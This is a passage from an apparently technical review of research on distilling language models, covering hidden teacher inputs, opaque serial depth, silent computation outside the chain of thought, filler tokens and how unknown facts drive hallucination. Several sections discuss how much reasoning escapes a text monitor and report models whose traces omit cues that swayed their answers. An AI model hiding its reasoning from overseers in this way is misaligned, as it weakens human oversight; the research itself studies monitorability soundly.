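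An obvious precaution is to tell the writer to reason step by step and withhold the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tested this instruction and a more threatening version. They put the scores on a common scale, where the low reference point was reasoning written without the answer and the high one was the answer itself pasted in as if it were reasoning.

| Instruction to the writer | Shared wording | Dependence at each token | Answer given away |
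|---|---|---|---|
| Write the reasoning | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |

The instruction slightly reduced the visible signs of the answer and increased the dependence at each token. Peng and colleagues compare this with the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep watching for the thought. They did not look for such monitoring inside the model, so the comparison is a conjecture. A plainer explanation is that a writer who is trying not to give away a particular answer has to choose words based on that answer, and a student without the answer cannot predict those choices.

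The effect on students was mixed. On MultiChallenge, a test of conversations over several turns, Qwen3-8B scored 38.2 after training on the plain backward-written traces, 35.5 with the "do not reveal" instruction, and 33.0 with the threats. On ArenaHard, a set of single open-ended requests, the scores for the same three conditions rose instead, from 50.8 to 51.5 to 52.8.

The largest drop came in mathematics. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on AIME 2025 before this training and 33.3 after training on plain backward-written reasoning. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to a confident style that fails when the answer is unknown, which fits what Kim and colleagues found. But much of the drop may come from the change of subject. The training questions came from a public chatbot site and included little competition mathematics, and there was no AIME score for a student trained on forward-written reasoning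 about the same questions. In a smaller comparison on ArenaHard, with 16,000 examples, training on forward-written reasoning gave a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for backward-written reasoning.

### Chemistry and base nine

Kim and colleagues set out to explain why the on-policy method they used had worked well in other subjects but not in mathematics. Hübotter and colleagues, who developed the method, had reported higher accuracy than GRPO and shorter responses on science questions, tool use and programming. In chemistry, the loss of doubt that did so much harm in mathematics came with rapid improvement.

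Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, meaning the variety of problems in training and testing. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions are a held-out tenth of the same set. The programming set has 131 problems, used for both training and testing. The mathematics set has about 14,000 problems, and the test problems come from elsewhere.

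They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with its long-reasoning mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME24 and MATH500, which were not in the training data, scores fell most when the training set was smallest. Narrow coverage therefore explains why scores rise on familiar problems, but it doesn't prevent losses on others. A model that improves on six types of chemistry question could be getting worse at other tasks, and a chemistry test would not show it.

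When problems are this similar, their solutions share a procedure, and a student can learn it without seeing the solutions. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) includes a clearer case among its 1,200 training runs. One task uses base-nine numerals without stating this in the question. The expression (153 − 140) + (−3 − (−2 − (−8))) equals 4 in base ten and 3 in base nine. The teacher has a worked solution that uses base nine, and the student has only the expression.

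The student could not determine from a single question which base to use. But the rule was the same in every example, so training could store it in the weights. On this task and another that reversed a familiar convention, training on the informed teacher's text raised accuracy well above the level reached by training on the student's own attempts, with almost no change on general benchmarks. Text written with a hidden solution is therefore not harmful in itself. It worked well here because the student lacked a single rule that it could learn once.

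### Which hidden inputs help

A gain after self-distillation may not come from the teacher having seen the solution. In a common set-up, the teacher also has the advantage of using the model's thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before it answers, while the student answers directly. Hossain and colleagues found that in Qwen3-1.7B, the thinking-mode template accounted for 55.0% of the divergence between teacher and student, and the content of the reference solution for 29.6%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the solution's content accounted for 17.3%.

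In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) therefore included a teacher in thinking mode that saw no reference solution. For the other teachers, they created six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 problems, with the same final answer in all six. The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved on held-out problems after 100 training steps.

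| What the teacher saw | Average length (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| Ordered steps | 284 | 2.80 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A narrative summary | 841 | 2.54 |
| The complete trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

Most of the gain appeared even when the teacher saw no reference, and showing it a wrong answer worked almost as well as showing it nothing. Students whose teacher saw the polished solution scored 1.30 points above the control, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, using the complete trace gave a score 2.0 points above the control at step 50. By step 100, all the students tested in that family scored below the original model.

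In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared showing the teacher the full solution with showing it a named strategy, a general framing of the problem, the problem's category, or the bare answer. The strategy, framing and category hints averaged between 18 and 39 tokens, against 657 for the full solution. Averaged over three competitions, the full solution worked best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the framing beat it by 1.4 points at 4 billion parameters, and the named strategy beat it by 1.6 points at 8 billion. The full solution produced the largest initial divergence from the student at every size, so initial divergence is a poor guide to how much the student will learn.

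These margins are small. The three competitions have ninety questions in total, so 1.6 points is about one and a half questions. Robert and Qader note that the same model's scores on such a test can differ by as much as fifteen points between two random seeds. Tian and colleagues repeated the framing and category conditions with three seeds and found positive average gains at the two larger sizes, which makes a real advantage more likely but does not establish a ranking. These two studies give little support to Robert and Qader's tentative ranking of the bare answer as the riskiest hidden input. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-1.7B gained about as much from the bare answer as from the complete trace. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the bare answer scored 1.8 points below the full solution at that size and came within 0.2 points of it at the two larger sizes.

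Whether a hint responds to the student's own attempt may matter more than how detailed it is. Robert and Qader report that Kara and Ersoy gave the teacher a critique that kept the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. This critique beat the reference solution by 5.27 points. The reference solution had shifted the teacher's probabilities throughout the attempt, including at tokens that were already right. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that a reference solution added little when an attempt was going well. In their continuation test on attempts that had ended correctly, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it.

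### What would reconcile the results

How the student reasons during training explains more of the disagreement than the choice of hint. Zhang and colleagues measured gains when students wrote direct answers of at most 1,024 tokens. When students wrote long chains of thought instead, with the same problems, references and tests, the gains had turned into losses by step 50. This happened with all three hidden inputs they tried in this condition, including the bare answer.

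The second condition is the cleaner test of missing context. Zhang and colleagues note that if teacher and student use the same mode, prompt, weights and sampling temperature, a teacher without a reference matches the student exactly and provides no training signal at the start. Any initial signal must then come from the reference and the text that introduces it. When the student answers directly, the teacher's thinking mode also supplies a signal, which the student can use without seeing the solution. Kim and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Qwen3-1.7B. A thinking teacher at first improved a student that answered directly and later made it worse, but when both used thinking mode, performance declined throughout.

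This also limits the explanation based on doubt. Zhang and colleagues found that hidden references made words such as "wait" less probable in both conditions, although one produced gains and the other losses. Reducing the training pressure on those words barely changed how often the students used them. Suppressing doubt may do the most harm to a model that solves problems by long trial and error. That would fit a result from Kaur and colleagues, reported by Robert and Qader, in which hidden solutions lowered the scores of thinking models by up to 17% but helped instruction-tuned ones. But Zhang and colleagues' switch also changed the length of the attempts and the share of each that the teacher scored, so they could not say which change caused the reversal.

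Some of the remaining conflict comes from when and how researchers measure. Tian and colleagues report each model's best result from eight checkpoints, chosen separately for each competition. A model that improves early and then declines, as in the runs by Yang and colleagues, would look like a success in such a table. Results also depend on how the teacher is updated. Kim and colleagues got worse results when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, while others had reported better ones. Zuin and colleagues found that as the teacher followed faster, accuracy on a new task first rose and then fell. The turning point varied by task, so both reports could be right.

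Whether self-distillation appears to help can also depend on the metric. According to Robert and Qader, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate from 71.9% to 73.4%, but reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in sixteen attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%.

Except in the base-nine task, the solutions hidden from the student in the mathematics experiments can be worked out from the question, unlike the bit in the file. A larger model is more likely to manage this, so it should gain less from a teacher that has the solution and lose less by imitating one. There is some evidence for both predictions. Hossain and colleagues found that self-distillation added 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion, although Tian and colleagues, using best-checkpoint scores, still found a gain of 4.5 points at the largest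 size. When Kim and colleagues ran both teacher and student in thinking mode, the loss on AIME24 was 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12.1% for Qwen3-8B. If the teacher had a private file instead of the solution, the harm should not shrink as models get larger.

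## How much of a model's computation stays out of its raw chain of thought?

A teacher model's trace can leave out work even when the student model sees exactly the same question. Suppose the teacher writes "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 + 92 = 500". The trace doesn't show how the teacher multiplied 17 by 24, because the network did that internally just before it produced "408". A student trained on this line has to do the multiplication in one step at the same point, or write a plausible number instead.

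Unlike the contents of a missing file, the product follows from the question, so a stronger student can work it out unaided. A weaker student could reach it by first writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, but the teacher's trace contains no example of that.

### What fits between two tokens

As Korbak and colleagues argued, long serial calculations have to pass through the text because a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through a written token. The more the network can do in one pass, the longer a calculation must be before this applies.

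Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) derive a numerical measure from this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They represent the network as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. Its opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path that passes through no readable text. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair.

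For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context length, the upper bounds on depth range from 4,490 steps at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion, so the bound grows far more slowly than model size. Each step is a single operation inside the network, such as an addition, so thousands of them amount to far fewer steps of reasoning in the everyday sense.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules for the circuit and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

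depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network), S is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the context adds 60 steps, doubling the width adds 240, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,160.

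Writing reasoning tokens has a much larger effect. With 1,000 of them, the longest path can run through 1,000 passes, or about five million steps, but each return from the top of the network to the bottom carries only one token.

Depth is an upper limit, and a model may use little of it. The shallowest circuit equivalent to a network may be much shallower than these bounds suggest, but finding it is probably intractable. The claim that some problems need more depth than a single pass provides also depends on widely believed but unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

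The bounds still limit what a smaller model can learn to do in one pass by imitating a larger one. A calculation that needs more than 4,490 successive steps cannot happen within one pass of the smallest Gemma model, though the largest might do it silently. Training on the larger model's trace won't let the smaller one do the calculation unless it learns to spread the work over several tokens. Developers can also train a model to fold several written steps into one pass. The model then does more of its work silently, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that the depth is unchanged, so the same limit applies.

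Some designs raise the limit on how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything. In continuous latent reasoning, the network's final internal state becomes its next input, with no token in between. Depth is then the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of such steps, so a long calculation need not produce any text. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000, and depth had grown slowly in recent years. There is less evidence about closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Since Astra's immediate predecessors may have been shallower than GPT-4, Sheffield and colleagues consider a two- or threefold increase over them possible. They also suggest that companies disclose when they distil from very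 deep models, because a shallow student model might inherit some of the dangers.

### What models solve without writing anything

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda asked 13 frontier models for immediate answers to three kinds of problem: multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables that a short piece of code assigns. Each prompt included ten solved examples. Where the interface allowed it, the researchers started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it had no room to reason first.

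Claude Opus 4.5 got 71.8% of the multiplications and 45.8% of the nested expressions right. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% and 99.8%, but the researchers could not start its answers for it through the interface, so they had to discard any attempt that contained written reasoning. This may have left an easier set of problems. They also report that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but that frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones without it. A limit on how much a model can compute without writing would produce this pattern, although the practical limit may be well below the theoretical one.

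A teacher model that can multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps has little need to include them in its trace. GLM-4.7 got 31.5% of these products right without reasoning, so if it imitated a trace that left out the steps, it would often give a wrong answer.

Models can solve many more word problems when they write out their reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tested two small models on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of them when told to give only the answer and 84.6% when it reasoned in writing. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 19.8% to 89.2%.

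### Meaningless tokens that raise accuracy

Baherwani and colleagues then placed a fixed sequence of filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a list of animals, between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every problem and in the solved examples. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. The table gives results for counting from 1 to 100 in six of the models for which the researchers could write the start of the answer.

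| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler (%) | With filler (%) | Multiplication, no filler (%) | With filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

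Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on nested arithmetic is unreliable. When asked to produce counting filler, the model wrote out real reasoning in about 90% of its outputs, and discarding those outputs probably left the easier problems.

Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, so it can help only with work that divides into parallel parts. It does not increase serial depth, because its text is the same whatever the network has computed and so cannot carry a result from a late layer back to an early one.

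Opus 4.5 appears to use filler tokens placed after a question to work on that question. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, but putting the same filler before the question raised it by only 1.6. The model's computation at each token can use only the text up to that point, so it cannot work on the question during filler that comes first. The comparison is imperfect because moving the filler also changes its distance from the answer.

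A test on Qwen3-235B, however, found a gain from filler that calculation about the particular question cannot explain. Without solved examples, filler made of counting tokens raised the model's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler from receiving any information from earlier text. The filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention, or the position at which the answer appears.

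Every type of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables, but none helped it with nested arithmetic. The choice of filler mattered more for Qwen3.5-397B. Lists of animals or fruits cut its multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs. Filler can therefore change the kind of response a model gives as well as how much it can calculate.

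The most direct evidence about imitation comes from an attempt to transfer the benefit to another model. Baherwani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on filler sequences and answers from Opus 4.5. They varied the filler, the selection of problems, and whether the loss covered the whole output or only the answer. Qwen learned to reproduce the filler and its accuracy improved, but it did just as well when it left the filler out.

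This is partly because a fixed sequence is easy to predict. Once the student has memorised it, almost all of the remaining loss is on the answer, so the student is in effect training on questions and answers alone. It may learn to calculate better, but the sequence contains no information about what the teacher computed at those positions. Reinforcement learning did not create the benefit either. On 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.62% with filler and 73.19% without, which is not a significant difference.

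### Answers inside the network before they reach the page

Researchers can also look for unwritten computation in the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Mehrafarin and colleagues saved these states while a model solved a GSM8K problem in writing. They then asked the same model to answer the problem directly, replaced one hidden state at the end of the prompt with a saved one from the same layer, and let the model continue. This is called activation patching.

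At least one such patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of problems for the Llama model and 99.7% for Qwen. These included many problems the model had got wrong in its original written attempt. When the researchers replaced patches that had worked with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7% still gave the right answer.

The 99% figures overstate what a typical hidden state contains, because one success among many attempts is enough. The researchers tried states from every token of the trace at about half of the layers, which is roughly 2,400 attempts for a 150-token trace in a 32-layer model. Success rates for individual patches are more informative. In Llama, states from the first quarter of the trace led to a correct answer 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. Both rates are above the 8.7% for direct answers, and the first quarter comes before most of the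 written arithmetic.

Even that does not show that the answer was already present in the patched state. The model could write several steps after a patch, and patches from verbs and names often led it to write a full solution. Early patches needed enough text for this, while later ones needed less. A state taken from step-by-step reasoning may have passed on only the tendency to reason in steps, with the model then solving the problem in writing. A random vector contains neither that tendency nor the answer, so using one as a control cannot separate the two explanations. A state from another question's chain could, because it would carry the tendency without the answer.

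Other studies read the hidden states without changing them. Boppana and colleagues (2026), cited by Baherwani and colleagues, recovered a model's final answer from its internal activity far earlier in the chain than a monitor reading the text could detect it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) describes a study in which hidden states indicated whether an answer would be correct before the relevant reasoning appeared. This signal made it possible to stop the model early with little or no loss of accuracy. But a network may hold information it never uses, so finding information in the states doesn't show that the model used it.

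If a network has settled on an answer early, it writes the rest of the trace with that answer available. It may then skip checks for the same reason as the teachers in the previous section that had seen the solution. Unlike those teachers, the network worked the answer out from the question, so an equally able student could do the same.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In a common test, they add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model then switches to B, the cue influenced it, and they check whether the trace mentions the cue. Wang concludes from such studies that reasoning models acknowledge influential cues more often than other models do, but still far from reliably.

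For a student, it matters where the cue was. If the cue is part of the question, the student sees it too and can learn the bad habit of following it without mentioning it. Such a trace is unfaithful but leaves out nothing the student needs. If only the teacher saw the cue, it is a hidden input, and all the earlier problems apply. In the backward-written reasoning that Peng and colleagues studied, for example, the known answer is such a cue.

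A trace can also misstate a calculation that the network got right. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces an example from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The model correctly works out that Aaron has 25 jewels, then writes that Siobhan, who has two fewer, has "2 - 25 = 23". The written subtraction gives −23, so the network must have reached 23 some other way. A student model trained on this line learns to complete a wrong subtraction with the right number, which it can do only if it also works out that number without writing the correct calculation.

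### Is the reasoning mainly in the network or in the text?

Wang separates three possible explanations for why written reasoning improves answers. The computation that determines the answer may happen in the sequence of hidden states, which the text captures only in part. The meaning of the written steps may drive the result. Or the model may benefit from extra computation, whatever form it takes.

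Wang argues that hidden states should be the default explanation of how models reason. Written traces are often unfaithful, and the network can hold information about the answer before it appears in the text. Researchers have also improved accuracy by adjusting a few internal features, without asking the model to write out steps. Extra computation explains why filler tokens help, but not why those particular features matter.

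The argument has limits, some of which Wang acknowledges. Many of the experiments changed the amount of computation along with the hidden states, so they do not isolate the effect of either. Wang also accepts that text can be essential to the reasoning when a task forces the model to write out its steps. Serial depth is one reason a task might do so. In Wang's view, a convincing case for the text would need an experiment that changes the meaning of a trace while holding the amount of computation fixed.

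Sullivan and Koller's swap test comes close to this. They trained three base models of between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, some by imitation of worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. For each of 128 questions, they recorded the model's trace, its answer and the probability it gave that answer. They then replaced the trace with one the model had written for a different question and measured the probability of the original answer again. The replacements were of similar length, so the amount of computation stayed roughly the same.

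The probability of the original answer fell in every model. It fell by an average of about 0.9 (for example, from 0.95 to 0.05) in the Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning, about 0.6 in the corresponding Llama models, and 0.4 in the Gemma models. Sullivan and Koller also cut traces short, and in nearly all the models the probability of the final answer rose as more of the trace became available.

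These results show that most of these models did not use their traces merely as filler, because a different trace of the same length would then have worked equally well. One Gemma checkpoint trained by imitation is a possible exception, since its average fall was only 0.05. Sullivan and Koller conclude that none of the models was reasoning invisibly, but this checkpoint's small fall is weak support for that claim, even though it is statistically significant.

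The test cannot show that a trace contains all the work. A GSM8K trace usually ends by stating the result, so a model that simply copies the last number would fail the swap completely, even if it had worked out that number without writing down the steps. For example, the model that wrote "2 - 25 = 23" could depend heavily on its trace for the final answer and still have done the subtraction silently. The replacement trace also leads towards a different answer, so it may mislead a model that could have managed without any trace. Comparing it with filler of the same length would help to separate the effect of losing useful text from the effect of reading misleading text.

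Sullivan and Koller chose weak models so that an easy dataset would be hard for them, and the Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning solved only 12% of the validation problems. Larger models can do more of this arithmetic without writing it out, so the results do not show how much those models rely on their chain of thought for the same questions.

Swapping content can also give the opposite result when the reasoning is not in words. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a chess model that replaced part of its written reasoning with continuous internal states. Substituting a single fixed vector or random noise for these states did not measurably change how often the model chose a legal move, but setting them to exactly zero cut its rate of legal moves from 61% to 9%. The zero test alone would have suggested that the model relied on what the states contained. This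 is one model on one task, but it shows that positions reserved for reasoning without words need not hold anything the model uses, and that the choice of replacement can change the test's result.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The network computes each written step internally, and the written steps carry results from one forward pass to the next. Wang's evidence is mostly about what happens within and ahead of the steps, while the swap test is about whether the answer depends on them. Imitation depends mainly on how much computation the teacher does between one written result and the next, compared with how much the student can do in the same space.

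A trace can also contain the results needed by the model that wrote it and still be hard for another model to use. Sullivan and Koller gave three separate language models the opening part of a trace, without the question, and asked them to guess its final answer. For Llama and Gemma, traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than traces from imitation. This was also true when the guessing models were copies of the same model trained on the same problems with a different random seed. Qwen did not show this pattern, probably because it could already solve many of the problems and had less to learn.

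Their explanation is that a reward for the final answer puts no direct pressure on the wording, so each training run can develop its own usage. One Llama trace refers to the "cost of the dog" when the question is about the cost of grooming it. A student model trained on such text has to learn what the words mean in it as well as how to solve the problem.

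## What if the missing knowledge is in the teacher's weights?

A product that the teacher calculates silently still follows from the question, but a fact that the teacher remembers may not. Suppose a user asks where to apply for a building permit in the town of Benedict, and the teacher writes, "Benedict is in Hubbard County, so apply to the county office there." Nothing in the context identifies the county. The teacher learned this fact during pretraining, its first training on a large body of text, and a student that never learned it cannot work it out from the question.

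### Why the mutual information can be zero

Conditional mutual information does not register the missing county, because the teacher's weights are the same in every training example.

Suppose a student is trained on one of two sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally common. In the first set, each answer depends on a file whose contents change at random every time the question comes up, so the student's loss stays at one bit per answer however long it trains. In the second, each question is about a different town, and the teacher answers from memory. The student can memorise all 1,000 answers and bring its loss on them to zero, but it has to guess about a 1,001st town, and its loss there is one bit again. In the loss decomposition, that bit is part of the divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Training can in principle remove it, because some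 setting of the student's weights would, but the student may never reach that setting from the examples it gets.

Yang and colleagues argue that a separate teacher with the same inputs as the student avoids the gap that affects a teacher holding a reference solution. Their formula does give a gap of zero in this case. But they treat a reference solution as random partly because the student can neither see nor derive it, and the same is true of a fact in a larger teacher's weights. If the student's ignorance is enough to create a gap, then the Hubbard County fact creates one too. Only their other reason, that a problem has many valid solutions, distinguishes the two kinds of teacher.

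The steady fall in divergence observed with a larger teacher doesn't settle the matter either. It shows the student was moving closer to the teacher, but the figure is an average over all the tokens in a response, so a few names the student cannot supply would hardly affect it.

Leo Gao's essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, written when GPT-3 was current, gives a reason to expect imitation errors even when the demonstrator and the model have the same information. Suppose using a calculator carries a small penalty. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses it, so a model that imitates the demonstrator but is worse at arithmetic will use it too seldom. Conversely, a model with more knowledge than its demonstrator learns to look up facts it could already recall. The model copies how often the demonstrator needed help, which may be very different from how often it needs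 help itself.

### Information that a particular student can use

Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that reader with a restricted set of predictors, V, and define

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f(Y|X) that any predictor f in V can reach

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

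Here H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that do not see X. The difference between the two is the usable information, or V-information. V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. Xu and colleagues use an encrypted message as an example. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so both versions contain the same Shannon information about whatever the reader wants to predict. But a language model can use the plain text and extract almost nothing from the encrypted version.

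For distillation, V is the set of predictors that the student can become. Combining this with the loss decomposition gives the lowest loss the student can reach at a token:

teacher's own randomness + I(Y_t;R|X, earlier tokens) + [H_V(Y_t|X, earlier tokens) − H(Y_t|X, earlier tokens)]

The bracket measures the information that the question and earlier text determine but the student cannot extract from them. Suppose the town name Benedict never appeared in the student's training data, and the student assigns equal probability to eight counties. The town determines the county, so H is zero, but H_V is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The bracket is therefore 3 bits, while the mutual information is zero.

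This result depends on the choice of V. If V included every predictor the network could represent, the 3 bits would fall to zero, because a network large enough to store the county could represent the right predictor. To reflect limited knowledge, V has to contain only the predictors the student can reach from its present weights with the available data. Xu and colleagues allow for statistical as well as computational limits, but nobody can write out such a set for a real model, so a developer has to train the student and measure its loss on unseen questions.

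Written steps can add usable information even when they add no Shannon information. The expression 17 × 24 already determines 408, but a weak student predicts 408 more reliably after reading the intermediate products 340 and 68. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional usable information, which measures how much one variable helps a particular predictor that already has another. Measuring what a trace adds to a question requires this conditional version, and the result can differ between students. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value can even be negative for a single example, which means the model would predict better if it ignored the input.

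### A shared fact, a rule and an isolated fact

Some unstated knowledge causes no difficulty. If the teacher writes, "The hotel is in Paris, so the bill will be in euros", the conclusion depends on the unstated facts that Paris is in France and that France uses the euro. A student that has already learned both facts needs nothing more.

Suppose a supplier's part numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and the teacher writes, "This number should end in 7, so the customer has mistyped it." One such trace does not reveal the formula, but a student trained on hundreds may learn it, because they all follow the same formula, and then be able to check numbers it has never seen. Some rules take far more examples to learn. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to predict the outputs of a small neural network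 with 420 random parameters. The model needed 50,000 examples to account for more than 90% of the variation in outputs on new inputs.

The student cannot work out Hubbard County from a rule like that. Knowing the counties of ten other towns would not tell it which county Benedict is in, so it can only memorise the answer. Meanwhile, it can reduce its loss by learning to name a county without hesitation. Suppose that before training, the student says "I don't know" about 40% of unfamiliar towns and guesses among eight equally likely counties for the rest. It is then right about 7.5% of unfamiliar towns and wrong about 52.5%. The teacher never says "I don't know", so training removes that response. The student is now right about 12.5% of unfamiliar towns and wrong about 87.5%, which means its accuracy has risen but it makes two-thirds more false statements.

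Gao suggests that reinforcement learning can correct this, because an overconfident model earns less reward. That holds only if a wrong answer earns less than admitting ignorance. If both earn zero, guessing earns more reward on average.

### What new facts do to old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model trains on facts it does not know. The question about Benedict comes from their data. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model without instruction training, and asked it each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. By this measure, 36% of the facts in the dataset were unknown.

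They then fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer pairs, keeping the number of pairs fixed and varying the share of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set would have made almost no difference to accuracy. The unknown facts lowered accuracy when training continued to 50 passes. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on a single category of fact.

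| Facts in the training set | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, at the peak | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions that it had originally answered reliably. Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a line to results from many training sets:

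accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities are shares of the training set. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned everything. On seven types of question missing from the training data, the two effects were less than half as large but had the same signs.

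This is good evidence that memorising new facts can damage recall of old ones, and that stopping early avoids most of the damage. It is weaker evidence about bluffing, because the test counted wrong answers and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The training text also contained only answers, whereas a reasoning trace places an unknown fact among steps the student may be able to follow.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two other findings that bear more directly on bluffing. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its training examples answered questions that were unfamiliar to it. A student would then pattern its guesses on the teacher's confident answers. Sun and colleagues found that learning a new fact makes the model more likely to produce the name in that fact even in unrelated contexts,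 so a student that memorises Benedict's county might start naming it for other towns. The 2025 paper does not dispute the basic effect, but it objects that earlier experiments mixed different types of knowledge in one training set, which makes it hard to tell which type causes the harm.

### Do small students lack knowledge or capacity?

A strong teacher is likely to omit more from its written reasoning, so a small student might learn better from a weaker one. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern after training models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and, separately, solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five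 mathematics benchmarks.

| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

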